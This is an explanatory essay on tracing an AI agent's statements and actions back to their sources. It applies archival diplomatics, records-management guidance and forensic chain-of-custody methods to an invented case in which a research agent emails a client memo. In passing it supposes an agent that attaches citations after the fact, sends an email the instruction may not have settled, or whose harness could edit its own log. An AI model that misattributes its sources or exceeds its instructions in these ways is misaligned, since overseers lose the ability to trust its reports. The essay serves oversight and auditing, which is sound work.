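# Tracing AI Agents' Claims and Actions to Their Sources with Chain-of-Custody Methods

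## What it takes to trace an agent's output to its sources

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as web search, file access or email as it goes. Tracing an agent's output means working out, usually after the run has ended, which inputs led to a particular statement or action, such as which web page a date in a memo came from or which instruction led to an email. The overseer is the person or organisation that must do this without having watched the agent. Archivists and courts have long faced similar problems. Archivists ask whether a document is what it purports to be (its authenticity) and whether its contents deserve belief as statements of fact (its reliability). Courts look for a chain of custody, the documented sequence of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. Agents add a complication because the software under examination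 usually writes the record of its own conduct.

### From an instruction to a cited claim and an email

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a web page or send a message. The text it receives when it produces an output is its context, which includes the user's instruction and, as the work goes on, the model's earlier replies and the results of tool calls. A second piece of software, the harness, runs the agent, carries out its tool calls and normally writes its log. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) proposes a definition with four parts: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the context; and controls, such as limits and checks, that work whether or not the model follows its instructions. A statement about what "the agent" did is therefore about both the model and the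 harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point about testing, where evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

More than one party may hold part of the history of a single agent run. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Other software performs the operation and returns the result to the conversation, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or stops for some other reason. That software usually belongs to whoever built the agent. But for web search and a few other tools, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, and it may run several searches there before the builder's application receives any response.

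Take an invented case. A consultancy uses a research agent to prepare a memo for a client about a government subsidy. On 3 November 2026 the run goes as follows:

1. The user's instruction, which asks for a memo to the client on when the subsidy closes, enters the context.
2. The model requests a web search. The harness arranges the search and adds the results to the context.
3. The model requests the government agency's page on the subsidy, and the text of that page joins the context.
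4. The model writes the memo, which contains the sentence "the subsidy closes on 30 June 2027" and a link to the agency's page.
5. The model requests the email tool, giving the client's address and the memo as arguments, and the harness sends the message.
6. The harness writes log entries for these events, most of them while the run is still going on.

The agency later edits the page. Somebody at the consultancy then wants to know where the date came from.

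### What the context, the citation and the log contain

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents and places passages from them in the context before the model writes. The passages supplement what the model learned in training, which researchers call its parametric memory. The date in the memo could therefore have come from the agency's page, another search result or training, and the sentence would look the same in each case.

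The content that enters an agent's context may also differ from what a person would see at the same address. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* returns the address, the content and the time of retrieval. The content may be an earlier copy stored in a cache, so it may lag behind the live page. If a developer has set a maximum length, the tool cuts off anything beyond it. With the February 2026 version of the tool, the model can also write code that filters a page first, so that only selected parts enter the context. OpenAI lets developers restrict its search tool to cached and indexed material. A source snapshot preserves these details, which a bare link to the agency's page does not. It is a stored copy of the source exactly as the agent received it, with the time and place of retrieval.

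In the citation format that OpenAI recommends to developers, each source in the context carries an identifier. The model writes a marker containing that identifier beside a sentence, and ordinary software later turns the marker into a link. A marker can point to a whole document, a block of text or a range of lines. OpenAI suggests blocks for most systems, because line ranges are harder for the model to produce and whole documents are imprecise for the reader. Anthropic's *Citations* feature supplies the cited passage along with its character position or page number, so an overseer doesn't have to search through a long PDF. In both systems, the pointer begins as text that the model generated, like the sentence it accompanies, and does not measure what the model relied on.

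An agent log is the record of a run. Developers also call a full record, with the model's outputs, tool calls and intermediate results, a transcript or trace. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) includes example log entries invented for teaching. A similar entry for the emailed memo might give the agent's version, the user it acted for, the tool, the recipient, the time and a hash of the attachment.

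A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data. It changes if the data changes, for example if someone replaces "2027" with "2028" in the memo. An overseer with a copy of the memo can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the log to confirm that the copy matches the file in the entry. This comparison doesn't show whether the date is right. Hashes can also link the entries of a log in a hash chain, which makes a later change to an entry detectable.

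### Why overseers depend on logs and citations

An overseer could repeat the agent's work for one subsidy page, but that becomes impractical when an agent runs for hours over many documents. The citations in the finished text also don't list everything the agent consulted. OpenAI notes that the sources behind an answer often outnumber the ones it cites, and provides the full list as a separate field. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the effort in checking an agent's research report goes into tracing rather than reading. Tracing here means finding out which passage supports which sentence, what the agent ignored and where the evidence conflicts.

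Running the agent again is a poor substitute for records of the original run, because model outputs vary between runs and the pages may have changed since, as the agency's page has. An overseer can therefore use only what the original run recorded. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events, from 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for another. As Zhao and colleagues point out, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent.

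### Six questions about the memo

An overseer who wants to know whether the closing date "checks out" may be asking any of six questions, which require different evidence.

| Question | What could answer it in the case of the memo |
|---|---|
| Did the source exist? | Evidence that the link led to a real agency page on 3 November 2026 |
| Is it the version the agent saw? | A source snapshot from the run, compared with the copy the overseer is reading |
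| Does it support the claim? | A reading of the snapshot against the sentence in the memo |
| Did the model use it? | A test of whether the sentence changes when the page is absent or gives another date |
| Is the log unaltered? | Hashes, checked against a value that the log's keeper cannot change |
| Is anything missing from the log? | A separate record of the same run, from a component outside the harness's control |

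Suppose the overseer clicks the link and the agency's page opens, but the agency has edited it since the agent fetched it. If the page now gives 31 March 2027 as the closing date, the overseer can't tell from the link alone whether the model got the date wrong or the agency changed it. A page can also disappear after an agent has quoted it accurately. Even a copy that someone else saved on 3 November may differ from what the agent received, if the agent's fetch returned an older cached version or cut the page off before the paragraph with the date.

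Now suppose the consultancy kept a snapshot. The overseer then has the right version and can check citation correctness, which is whether the cited source supports the statement. The page might give 30 June 2027 as the last day for only one class of applicant, or as a provisional date, in which case it would not support the statement. An overseer who checks the edited page instead could wrongly accept or reject the citation, because the edit may have added the support or removed it. If the agency published a wrong date, a memo that repeats it has a correct citation for a false claim. Answering all six questions does not settle whether the agency's page should be believed, which archivists call reliability.

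A citation is faithful if the model relied on the cited source when it wrote the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) explains how faithfulness differs from correctness, using the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and a retrieved document that says so. A model may take the answer from the document, or it may produce the answer from its training and then attach the document because it agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. The sentence and citation are identical in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from them which one happened. In the memo, the model might have taken the date from a newspaper article among the search results and attached the agency's link afterwards, which would make the citation correct but unfaithful.

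The reverse is also possible, since a model can rely on a page but misread it. Wallat and colleagues would not call such a citation faithful, because their definition requires the document both to support the statement and to have a causal effect on it. If "faithfulness" refers only to reliance and "correctness" to support, the citation can be described as faithful but incorrect.

A client who only wants to know when the subsidy closes can stop at a snapshot that supports the date, provided the agency is trustworthy. But the consultancy may also need to find every memo that a bad source has affected. If the date actually came from the newspaper article and the newspaper later prints a correction, the memo's citations won't lead back to the article. Wallat and colleagues add that in fields such as law and medicine, it can be hard to judge whether a source supports a claim, which makes it important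 to know how the model arrived at its answer.

A good log can show that the agency's text was in the context when the model wrote the sentence, so the model could have used it. But the newspaper article was in the context as well, so the log doesn't settle whether the model used the agency's text. Rasheed and colleagues make the related complaint that agent logs in general record queries, retrieved papers and executed code but leave out the links between each claim and its evidence.

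The log matters even more for the email, because a tool call normally carries no citation. The call's source is whatever in the context led the agent to make it. That was presumably the user's instruction, though the instruction asked for a memo to the client and may not have settled whether the agent should send it. If the agent reported that the email was on its way, that claim would also need a delivery record to support it. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome in the same way. In its example, an agent ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

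Finally, the log itself must have integrity, meaning that its entries have not changed since the harness wrote them, and completeness, meaning that it contains every relevant event. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Hearsay* that the harness both calls the tools and writes the record, while the person who examines the record was not there. A hash that the harness computes over its own record can show that the record is unchanged, but not that the entries were true or complete to begin with. If the harness never logged the newspaper article, every hash in the log would still verify, and the agency's page would look like the only possible origin of the date. A complete log can also lack integrity, for example if somebody later altered the recipient's address in one of its entries.

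An omission from the agent's log can be detected only by using something outside the log. In Zhao and colleagues' scenario, a mail gateway serves as a second writer. It keeps its own list of deliveries and computes each attachment's hash itself, so an email missing from the agent's log would still appear in the gateway's. The consultancy's mail gateway could do the same for the memo's delivery, but it would have no record of the newspaper article. Finding the article would require a separate record of what the agent fetched or of the text sent to the model, and someone would have had to set that up before 3 November.

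## What archivists require before they trust a record

Archivists often have to judge a document long after everyone who handled it has gone. To do this they use diplomatics, the study of how people create documents and pass them on, what form the documents take, and how they relate to the facts described in them. The name comes from *diploma*, which first meant a folded document and later a sovereign's deed.

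### From royal charters to electronic records

In the ancient world a document counted as authentic if a temple, public office or archive had kept it. As Duranti explains in *Diplomatics* (1989), people abused this rule by placing forgeries in official repositories. Justinian's law code introduced some practical tests of authenticity in the sixth century, but only for documents of its own time.

A general method for authenticating documents grew out of a dispute between religious scholars. In 1675 the Jesuit Daniel van Papenbroeck published principles for judging old parchments, and wrongly declared a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I to be a forgery. His mistake discredited a class of royal charters, most of which belonged to the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine, replied in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*. He sorted about two hundred documents into categories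 and compared their material, ink, script, language, formulas and seals, so that he could state what a genuine document of a given time and place should look like.

In the nineteenth century Julius Ficker noticed that the dates on some documents did not match the places where rulers had issued them. He concluded that an act and its documentation can happen at different times. The same can be true of an agent's log if the harness records an email some time after the agent sent it.

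Luciana Duranti, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, argued that Mabillon's discipline could also serve modern offices. She and Heather MacNeil applied it to electronic records in a project that began in 1994. Their paper *The Protection of the Integrity of Electronic Records* breaks a record down into its medium, form, content, context, the persons involved, the action it belongs to and its links to other records. A paper letter holds most of these together, but in an electronic system they are separate unless somebody deliberately connects them. The subsidy memo's text, for example, may sit in one file and the client's address in a log, while the page that supplied the closing date may survive only in a search provider's cache.

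### Reliable, accurate and authentic

Duranti and MacNeil define reliability as a record's ability to stand for the facts it is about. Reliability depends on how complete the record's form is and how tightly its creation was controlled, for example by rules about who may write it. A record is authentic if it is exactly as reliable as it was when its creator made or received it and set it aside, so an unreliable record can still be authentic.

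*AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives* (Duranti, 2025) lists accuracy as a quality of authoritative records, along with reliability, authenticity and usability. A record is accurate, in the ordinary sense, if the names, dates and figures in it are correct. Good control over how a record is made doesn't guarantee accuracy, and a careless process can still produce an accurate record by luck.

An authentic record can therefore be false. Duranti's 1989 example is a certificate that a public authority issues according to all the rules but that contains untrue information. Conversely, people in the Middle Ages whose documents had burned sometimes made new ones with the same content and counterfeit seals. These were forgeries, although the rights they described were real.

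Both cases could arise with the memo. If the agency published the wrong closing date, a faithful copy of its page is an authentic record of a false statement. If the consultancy lost the memo, asked the agent to write it again dated 3 November 2026, and filed the new version as the original, that version would be a forgery even if every word were true. An agent can produce such a replacement in seconds, so an overseer who finds a plausible memo in the file still needs evidence that it is the one the client received.

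### Identity, integrity and the archival bond

Duranti later directed InterPARES, an international research project on preserving electronic records that began in 1999. The project's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) divides authenticity into identity and integrity. A record's identity consists of the attributes that distinguish it from every other record. A record has integrity if it is complete and uncorrupted in its essential respects, meaning the message it was meant to communicate is unaltered.

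This test is looser than a comparison of hashes. InterPARES accepts that the stored bits of a record may change, as long as the content and any required elements of form stay the same. An authentic copy of an email may need only the text, the date and the names of the people involved, whereas a copy of a map must keep its colours. If software converts the subsidy memo to another file format, its hash will change, but an archivist could still regard the memo as intact. Even a matching hash would not show whose memo it is.

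One identity attribute, the archival bond, has no obvious counterpart in software logging. It links a record to the ones before and after it and to every other record of the same activity. The bond arises when somebody makes or receives a record and files it. In a paper file, the physical order shows the bond, since a letter lies between the query it answers and the reply it received. An electronic system has to record the bond explicitly, for instance with a classification code. For the memo, the bond would join the user's instruction, the search results, the stored copy of the agency's page, the memo and the email as parts of one job for one client.

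Duranti and MacNeil apply the idea strictly. A database query produces a record only if someone makes the query in the course of a business action and both the query and the reply join the records of that action. By this test, the newspaper article among the agent's search results becomes a record only if the consultancy keeps the results with the records of the job. They also refuse to count a "virtual document", one made of pointers to data that may change, as a record, because it could be ten different documents within ten minutes. A log that stores the address of the agency's page instead of its text has the same defect. Even a complete set of bonds shows only that the records belong together and can't establish which of them the model relied on.

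### The memo, field by field

Requirement A.1 lists the attributes that a record's creator should state explicitly and link inextricably to the record. InterPARES treats an attachment as part of the record it accompanies, so the record here is the email together with the memo. The last column of the table assumes the kind of log entry that Zhao and colleagues' teaching example suggests, but logs in real products vary.

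| Attribute in A.1 | Value for the memo | In the log entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The consultancy, in whose name the memo goes out | No, only a user account |
| Writer | No person fits exactly | Only the agent's version |
| Originator | The holder of the sending email address | Only if the entry names the email account |
| Addressee | The client | Yes |
| Action or matter | Advice on when the subsidy closes | No |
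| Date of the record | 3 November 2026 | Roughly, from the time of the entry |
| Date of receipt | When the email reached the client | No |
| Archival date | When somebody adds the memo to the client's file | No |
| Date of transmission | When the email left the consultancy's system | Roughly, from the time of the tool call |
| Archival bond | The reference code of the client's file | No, or at most a run number |
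| Attachments | The memo itself | Yes, by its hash |
| Handling office | The team that advises the client | No |
| Office of primary responsibility | The office that keeps the official copy | No |
| Annotations | For example, an employee's later note that the date is provisional | No |
| Technical modifications | For example, conversion of the memo to another format | No |

InterPARES treats the attributes up to and including "attachments" as evidence of identity and the last four as evidence of integrity. Most of what the entry contains helps a developer reconstruct the tool call. Most of the missing fields would connect the call to an organisation and its business.

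The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* states that AI systems are not designed for recordkeeping and usually lack adequate functions for it. It tells agencies to export the records they must keep, with their metadata, to a system that has those functions. This weakness predates AI. *Contemporary Archival Diplomatics as a Method of Inquiry* (MacNeil, 2004) reports that the organisations in InterPARES's case studies took more care to protect their records' integrity than to establish their identity, and that most of their systems did not explicitly express the archival bond.

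The gaps would start causing problems for the consultancy after a year or so. An overseer might find an entry whose hash matches the memo, but the user account in it belongs to someone who has left, and nothing shows which client matter the run served or whether anyone reviewed the result. The answers may be in billing records and old emails. InterPARES called for explicit attributes because a preserver would otherwise have to acquire enormous amounts of documentation to establish a few basic facts.

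### Who wrote the memo?

The fields for persons are the hardest to fill in. The consultancy that deployed the agent, the vendor that supplied the model, and the employee who gave the instruction all contributed to the memo.

InterPARES defines a record's author as whoever has the authority and ability to issue it, or the party on whose behalf or orders someone else issues it. By this definition, the consultancy is the memo's author, even if nobody there read it. The employee who gave the command was acting for the firm. The vendor did not authorise the memo and probably doesn't know it exists.

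The writer is the person who has the authority and capacity to articulate the content. If a junior consultant drafts a memo for a partner, the junior consultant is the writer. In the agent's case the model chose the words, but InterPARES means a physical or juridical person, and a model is neither. The definition also assumes that one person has both the authority and the capacity. Here the employee had the authority to write the memo but wrote only an instruction, and the vendor provided the capacity but had no authority over the advice. Naming the employee as writer would hide the fact that no person chose the words, while naming the model would list a writer that cannot be held responsible for them.

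Human review would partly fix this. An employee who checked and rewrote the memo before it went out could fairly count as its writer. The National Archives of Australia makes users responsible for reviewing what an AI assistant produces. If an agency accepts AI content as a final record without review, it should mark the record as AI-generated. It should also mark an unreviewed transcript as unconfirmed.

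The originator is the person the sending address belongs to. If the agent used the employee's mailbox, the employee is the originator and may not have known the email would go out. If the agent used a mailbox set up for it, the consultancy is the originator. Duranti and MacNeil want the originator recorded separately because the person responsible for sending a record may differ from its author and writer, and agents make that more likely.

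Duranti pointed out in 2025 that under existing frameworks AI systems are not the authors responsible for the actions they carry out, and would not become so unless legislation recognised them as juridical persons.

### Presuming authenticity and verifying it

Archivists and courts have traditionally presumed that records are authentic if their creator relies on them in the ordinary course of business. For electronic records InterPARES asks for more support, because people and systems can alter them without leaving a visible trace. A.1 supplies part of it. The rest comes from seven controls over how the creator handles its records:

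- **A.2, access privileges.** The creator decides who may create, change, annotate, move or destroy records, and enforces this. Enforcement includes an audit trail of what each officer did to each record. A consultancy whose agent could edit its own log would fail here.
- **A.3, loss and corruption.** The creator has procedures to prevent, discover and correct them, such as regular back-ups.
- **A.4, media and technology.** The records keep their identity and integrity when storage decays or software changes.
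- **A.5, documentary forms.** The creator fixes the form of the records for each procedure, as the consultancy might do with a template for client memos.
- **A.6, authentication.** If the law or the organisation needs someone to declare records authentic, there are rules on which records, who declares it and how.
- **A.7, the authoritative record.** Where several copies exist, the creator has a procedure for identifying the official one.
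- **A.8, transfer.** When records leave the live system, the creator has settled what documentation must go with them.

The more of these benchmarks a creator meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger the presumption that its records are authentic. An archivist bases this presumption on how the creator made and kept its records in general, and so can make it without examining the particular memo.

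If the presumption is weak, the archivist has to verify authenticity by examining the records and reliable information from elsewhere. InterPARES's methods include comparing the records with copies that someone else has kept or with a register of incoming and outgoing records, analyzing the text, examining the medium forensically, studying audit trails, and obtaining testimony from a trusted third party. An overseer could compare the consultancy's memo with the copy in the client's inbox and use the mail gateway's list of deliveries as the register.

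An audit trail is weaker verification if the harness wrote both the trail and the record being checked, because agreement between them would show only that the harness was consistent. InterPARES similarly says that attributes corroborate a record's identity if the creator also enters them independently in a register.

The traditional presumption is also weaker for agent logs. A business that acts on its ledgers has a reason to keep them correct, and people find errors as they use them. Agent logs are by-products of business too, but many firms may not rely on them, or even consult them, until something goes wrong.

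### Copies and unbroken custody

A second set of requirements applies to the preserver, the person or organisation that looks after records once their creator no longer needs them. The preserver must meet every requirement in this set before vouching for a copy. Under B.1, it must show that custody was unbroken, that its security controls work, and that reproduction does not change the content. B.2 requires it to document each reproduction, including the date, the person responsible, how the copy relates to the record the creator handed over, and the effect on form, content, accessibility and use. If the preserver knows a copy is not fully faithful, it must document that where users can find it. Under B.3, the archive's description of the records must include any changes to them since they were created.

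The rule about unfaithful copies applies well to web retrieval. InterPARES distinguishes a simple copy, which reproduces only the content, from an imitative copy, which also reproduces the form. An agent that receives the plain text of the agency's page has at best a simple copy. If the page listed closing dates by class of applicant in a table, the text might no longer show which date belongs to which class. A snapshot of that text would accurately record what the agent received, but the consultancy should still note that the layout is missing and whether the fetching tool cut the page short.

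Unbroken custody also provides less assurance for electronic records than for paper. In *Providing Grounds for Trust II*, MacNeil reports InterPARES's conclusion that an archive cannot preserve an electronic record itself, only the ability to reproduce it. Software must turn the stored bits back into a readable document each time, and may alter the document in the process. InterPARES therefore widened the chain of custody into a "chain of preservation", which also covers storage, retrieval and display. A consultancy could keep its log files secure and still mislead an overseer if a new version of the log viewer left out a field.

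A digitally signed record still needs a trusted custodian. According to InterPARES's *Principles and Criteria*, digital signatures can identify a sender and show that nothing changed in transmission, but they cannot by themselves establish a record's identity and integrity over the long term. A trusted custodian must also have no reason to alter the records or let others do so. The consultancy would not qualify if the client sued it over the memo.

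### Paradata, or documenting the tool as well as the record

The fifth phase of the InterPARES project, InterPARES Trust AI (2021–2026), turned to AI and adopted the term paradata. Paradata is information about the procedures and tools used to create or process a record, how the tools operated, and who used them, whereas metadata describes the record itself. *Positioning paradata* (Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh, 2023) traces the idea to the survey researcher Mick Couper, who saw in the 1990s that respondents' keystrokes in computer surveys could help evaluate the surveys. Scholars who digitally reconstruct historical sites later used the term for their record of interpretive decisions.

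Feliciati and Duranti (2025), in *The responsible use of Artificial Intelligence in archives*, distinguish accountable AI from explainable AI. Accountability requires a record of the decisions to choose a tool and to train it on particular data for a particular purpose, because identifiable people or organisations are responsible for those decisions. An explanation of how an algorithm works does not assign responsibility to anyone. The InterPARES researchers identified two types of paradata from a case study at the Bank of Canada's archive. Technical paradata includes training data and parameters, logs, the tool's version and vendor documentation. Organisational paradata includes the AI policy, staff training and impact assessments.

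For systems that act, Duranti adds operational paradata, organised around a cycle borrowed from control engineering. Sensors take in information, a controller selects a response, actuators carry it out, and the sensors register the effects. In the memo example, the fetched page is sensor input, the model's request to send the email is the controller's output, the email tool is the actuator, and the message in the client's inbox is the effect. Duranti stresses that the relation between these items often matters most, so the records must link each intermediate step to the decision it led to, rather than only list events in chronological order. However, much of this work concerns tools that archivists use on their own collections, and the case study dealt with an archive, so it does not test the scheme on commercial agents.

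Some scholars doubt that the term "paradata" is needed. Cameron and colleagues quote Mark Mudge, who works on digital heritage and called the boundary between paradata and metadata a "distinction without a difference". They reply that paradata is an analytical category that helps archivists notice what existing documentation leaves out, and that existing metadata fields may hold much of the paradata. On that view, the consultancy needs no separate paradata file if someone can find out which model and settings produced the memo and who approved their use.

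### When AI material becomes a federal record

The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) applies the legal definition of a record to AI materials in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. William Fischer, the acting chief records officer, sent it to agencies on 21 August 2026 as memorandum AC 11.2026. The guidance's central point is that using an AI platform does not in itself create federal records. Whether a prompt, output or audit trail is a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as using it in official business, relying on it in a decision, circulating it or bringing it into an agency system.

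In one NARA scenario, an employee asks an AI platform preliminary questions for a white paper, then changes the topic and never uses or shares the answers. She had turned on the audit trail in case she needed to refer back to them, but the material is probably not a record. In another scenario, an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform. When its security department suspects an employee of misusing resources and captures that person's audit trail for an investigation, the trail becomes a federal record.

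The US National Archives and Records Administration states that keeping an audit trail inside the AI system does not by itself make the trail a record, and agencies need no approved schedule to dispose of non-records. Unless another rule or policy applied, an agency could therefore delete the trail of an agent's work before anyone knew that investigators would need it.

If a federal agency had run the subsidy agent, the memo it emailed to an outside party would very likely be a record. The newspaper article among the search results might not be, because NARA does not necessarily treat information that a third-party platform passively retains as "received" by the agency. An intermediary record, meaning one used to create a later record, can be destroyed once the later record exists. A draft of the memo or a saved copy of the agency's page could fall into this class. Agencies can still decide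 that they need such material for longer. NARA gives the example of an agency that keeps the prompts from an AI search in a freedom-of-information case because it may have to describe the search in a declaration.

The National Archives of Australia starts by treating all AI-generated content that an agency creates or receives as Commonwealth records, then decides how long to keep it based on value and risk. In practice, it too expects agencies to discard most prompts. But if an agency's risk assessment requires prompts and inputs as evidence and the agency can't retain them, the Archives says it should consider whether AI is appropriate for the task. NARA's guidance has no such test. Its list of common uses includes research questions, summaries, first drafts, meeting transcripts and revision, but no systems that send emails or take other actions by themselves.

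### Objections to the archival approach

Diplomatics developed from the study of charters whose form a royal chancery prescribed, and modern systems often have no comparable rules for the form of a record. MacNeil, who chaired the InterPARES group on authenticity, made this criticism. The project's researchers had drawn up a model of an ideal electronic record and planned to revise it after studying real systems. Many of those systems were fluid databases in which it was hard to tell where one record ended and another began. After the second round of case studies, the project kept the model unchanged and revised its selection criteria to choose systems that fit it better.

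MacNeil replies that the model still works as what the sociologist Max Weber called an ideal type, a deliberate simplification that helps an investigator see where reality departs from it. This seems right for agent logs. The table above was useful for exposing missing fields, but a log entry without an "office of primary responsibility" is not necessarily untrustworthy. The case studies suggest looking at the procedures and technology surrounding a record, since these seemed to be why the organisations trusted their records, while elements of documentary form supported few general conclusions about authenticity. However, the researchers had not broken down the procedures and technology far enough to learn what the audit trails contained.

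Cameron and colleagues raise a related objection. They argue that existing documentation practice assumes human agency, and ask where an AI system would go in a metadata standard with separate categories for agents and business processes. The concept of an author still applies fairly well, since a king was the author of charters he did not compose. The concept of a writer applies less well, because part of the reason to trust a record was that a competent official had drawn it up. Paradata such as test results for the model and harness can partly substitute for the official's qualifications, but those results measure general performance and are little help in judging a single closing date.

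The British archivist Hilary Jenkinson valued records as impartial because their makers had not produced them with future readers in mind. Paradata lacks this impartiality because people design it for future readers. Cameron and colleagues raise this problem but do not resolve it. The problem affects some agent records more than others. A harness that logs tool calls for debugging produces records close to the kind Jenkinson valued, whereas a model's account of why it chose a date is written for whoever asked.

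The most far-reaching criticism comes from the records continuum, a model that Frank Upward and other Australian archivists developed in the 1990s. They treat creating, capturing, organising and sharing records as dimensions that can all apply at once, and reject the idea of a life cycle in which records are first active in an office and then historical in an archive. Controls therefore have to be in place from the start. Chris Hurley, writing in this tradition, holds that an organisation must document in advance who is accountable, for what, to whom and by what criteria. Duranti and MacNeil had proposed the kind of division these critics oppose, with creators in charge of active records and professional archivists holding exclusive custody afterwards.

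Duranti and MacNeil defend custody by a neutral party because creators are held to account through their records, and so have an interest in what those records show. InterPARES has partly met the criticism about timing, since its *Principles and Criteria* describes preservation as beginning when a record is created. With agents, the continuum theorists are right that late custody cannot help much, because an archive that receives the log a year later cannot fill any gaps the harness left in it. Duranti and MacNeil's worry about interest also remains. The consultancy could meet both concerns better by sending log entries to an outside custodian during the run, although that would not fill any gaps in them.

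## How courts and investigators document the handling of evidence

Investigators usually hold evidence for months or years, while an archive may hold a record for centuries before anyone doubts it. Investigators can also expect an opponent whose job is to find fault with how they handled the evidence. Their main defence is the chain of custody, the record of that handling. Under the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), the chain also covers each analysis of an item and what finally became of it. The UN's human rights office (OHCHR) wrote the protocol with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, for people who use public online material to investigate war crimes and other abuses.

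A complete chain of custody supports the conclusion that the item in court is the one the collector took and that any change since then was recorded. It isn't evidence that the item's contents are true, since a police officer can keep perfect custody of a forged letter. It also doesn't cover what happened before collection. If someone doctors a photograph on Monday and an investigator saves it on Tuesday, the record will start on Tuesday and omit the alteration. For the subsidy memo, custody can therefore show only that the overseer is reading the version of the page that the agent received.

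### From identification to transfer

ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard for the first stages of handling digital evidence, covers four activities: identification, collection, acquisition and preservation (ISO/IEC, 2012). Identification means finding the devices or data that may matter. Collection means taking away a device such as a phone, and acquisition means copying the data. An agent's overseer seldom has a device to take away, so the work is mostly acquisition. OHCHR uses "collection" more loosely, for any capture of online content.

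Before capturing an item, OHCHR's investigators ask whether it looks relevant and reliable at first sight, whether it is likely to disappear, whether it is safe to download, and what duties come with holding it. A consultancy could answer most of these questions once for all its runs, for example by keeping a snapshot of every page whose text enters the context.

The investigator or the capture tool computes a hash at the point of collection, because a hash can reveal only changes made after it is computed. If the harness saves a page in the morning and nobody hashes the file until evening, the hash won't reveal an edit made in between. Accepted hash functions change over the years, and OHCHR refers investigators to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for the current ones.

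The original file then becomes the evidentiary copy, which nobody may alter. Investigators analyze working copies, kept in a separate storage system if possible, and document every copy they make. OHCHR repeats the usual advice to keep at least three copies on at least two types of storage, with one copy at a different location. Storage media decay, so the custodian should also regularly recompute the hashes of random samples.

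Every handover needs an entry as well. The European edition of the standard, ISO/IEC (2016), has an annex on the minimum documentation for transferring evidence. Deletions need a log too, and OHCHR wants it to record what was deleted, who deleted it, when and why. A firm that purges its agent logs every ninety days would benefit from keeping a deletion log, because without one, a missing agent log looks the same whether the firm deleted it on schedule or after a complaint.

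### Capturing a web page

OHCHR lists eight things to capture from a web page. It treats the address, the source code and a full-page capture as the minimum for evidence in court, although standards vary between jurisdictions. The entries below, like the rest of the memo case, are invented.

| What OHCHR asks for | Entry for the agency's page |
|---|---|
| Web address | The full address of the subsidy page |
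| Source code | The page's HTML file, as a browser received it |
| Full-page capture | An image of the whole page, with the date and time |
| Embedded media | None |
| Embedded metadata | The date of last update in the page's code, 14 September 2026 |
| Contextual data | The agency's linked notice on who may apply |
| Collection data | Run 83 of the research agent; the employee who started it; software versions; the address of the machine that made the request; 3 November 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
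| Hash values | One for each file |

The source code matters because it contains much more than a reader sees on the screen. OHCHR tells investigators to synchronise the computer's clock with a time server, since a wrong clock makes every later entry doubtful. In the protocol's model form, the collector lists the hashes of all the captured files and then hashes the list, so a custody log can cover all the files with a single hash. If someone later alters a file and updates the list to match, the list will no longer match its own hash.

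An agent complicates three of these items. The full-page capture is meant to show what the collector saw, but the agent in the memo case received text from a fetching tool and saw no page. The consultancy needs a ninth item, the exact text the tool returned, and should keep the browser's capture with it. If the vendor fetches pages on its own servers, as Anthropic does with some tools, the consultancy doesn't control the machine that makes the request and may not be able to find its address. Where an investigator would enter their own name as the collector, the nearest equivalent for an agent is a run number and the name of the employee who started the run.

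An agent's overseer should depart from the protocol on one point, by keeping the text of every search result. OHCHR tells investigators to record the searches that led to relevant material but not every result, because recording them all would be burdensome and prove little. That is sensible for a person who glances at ten results and opens one, but a model receives the text of all ten, and any of them can affect what it writes. In the memo case, the search results included the newspaper article that might be the true origin of the date. The harness already has this text, so keeping it takes little effort, though there may be reason to keep confidential material for a shorter time.

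### The custody log and a dispute over the date

Suppose the agency edits its page on 20 November 2026 and brings the closing date forward from 30 June to 31 March 2027. The client, relying on the memo, applies on 12 April. The agency rejects the application as late, and the client blames the consultancy, pointing to the agency's page, which now gives 31 March. The consultancy's custody log for the page is shown below. A real log would name the people.

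| Time (UTC) | Event | Responsible | Hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Nov 2026, 10:42 | The fetching tool returns the page's text and the harness saves it | Harness, run 83 | Computed |
| 3 Nov 2026, 10:42 | A separate browser saves the source code and an image of the page | Capture service | Computed |
| 3 Nov 2026, 10:43 | The package enters a store that does not allow overwriting | IT manager | Match |
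| 1 Feb 2027, 02:00 | The store checks a random sample of files, including this package | IT manager | Match |
| 20 Apr 2027, 09:15 | The overseer receives a working copy | Records manager | Match |
| 22 Apr 2027, 14:30 | The client's lawyer receives a copy | Records manager | Match |

The overseer recomputes the hashes of the working copy, compares them with the list, and then opens the text that the tool returned. If the text gives 31 March, the memo was wrong from the start. If both the text and the browser's image give 30 June, the memo repeated what the agency was publishing that morning, and the edit came later. If the text gives 30 June but the image gives 31 March, this suggests that the tool supplied an old cached copy. In that case the agent reported its source accurately, but the client still has a fair complaint. The overseer needs the browser's image to distinguish an old cached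 copy from a later edit.

The client's lawyer can object that the consultancy wrote every line of this log. Someone at the firm could have built the whole package in April, with matching hashes and false dates. The table can't rule that out, but evidence from outside the firm could, such as the agency's edit history, a public web archive's copy from early November, or a record of the package's hash held by a third party since 3 November.

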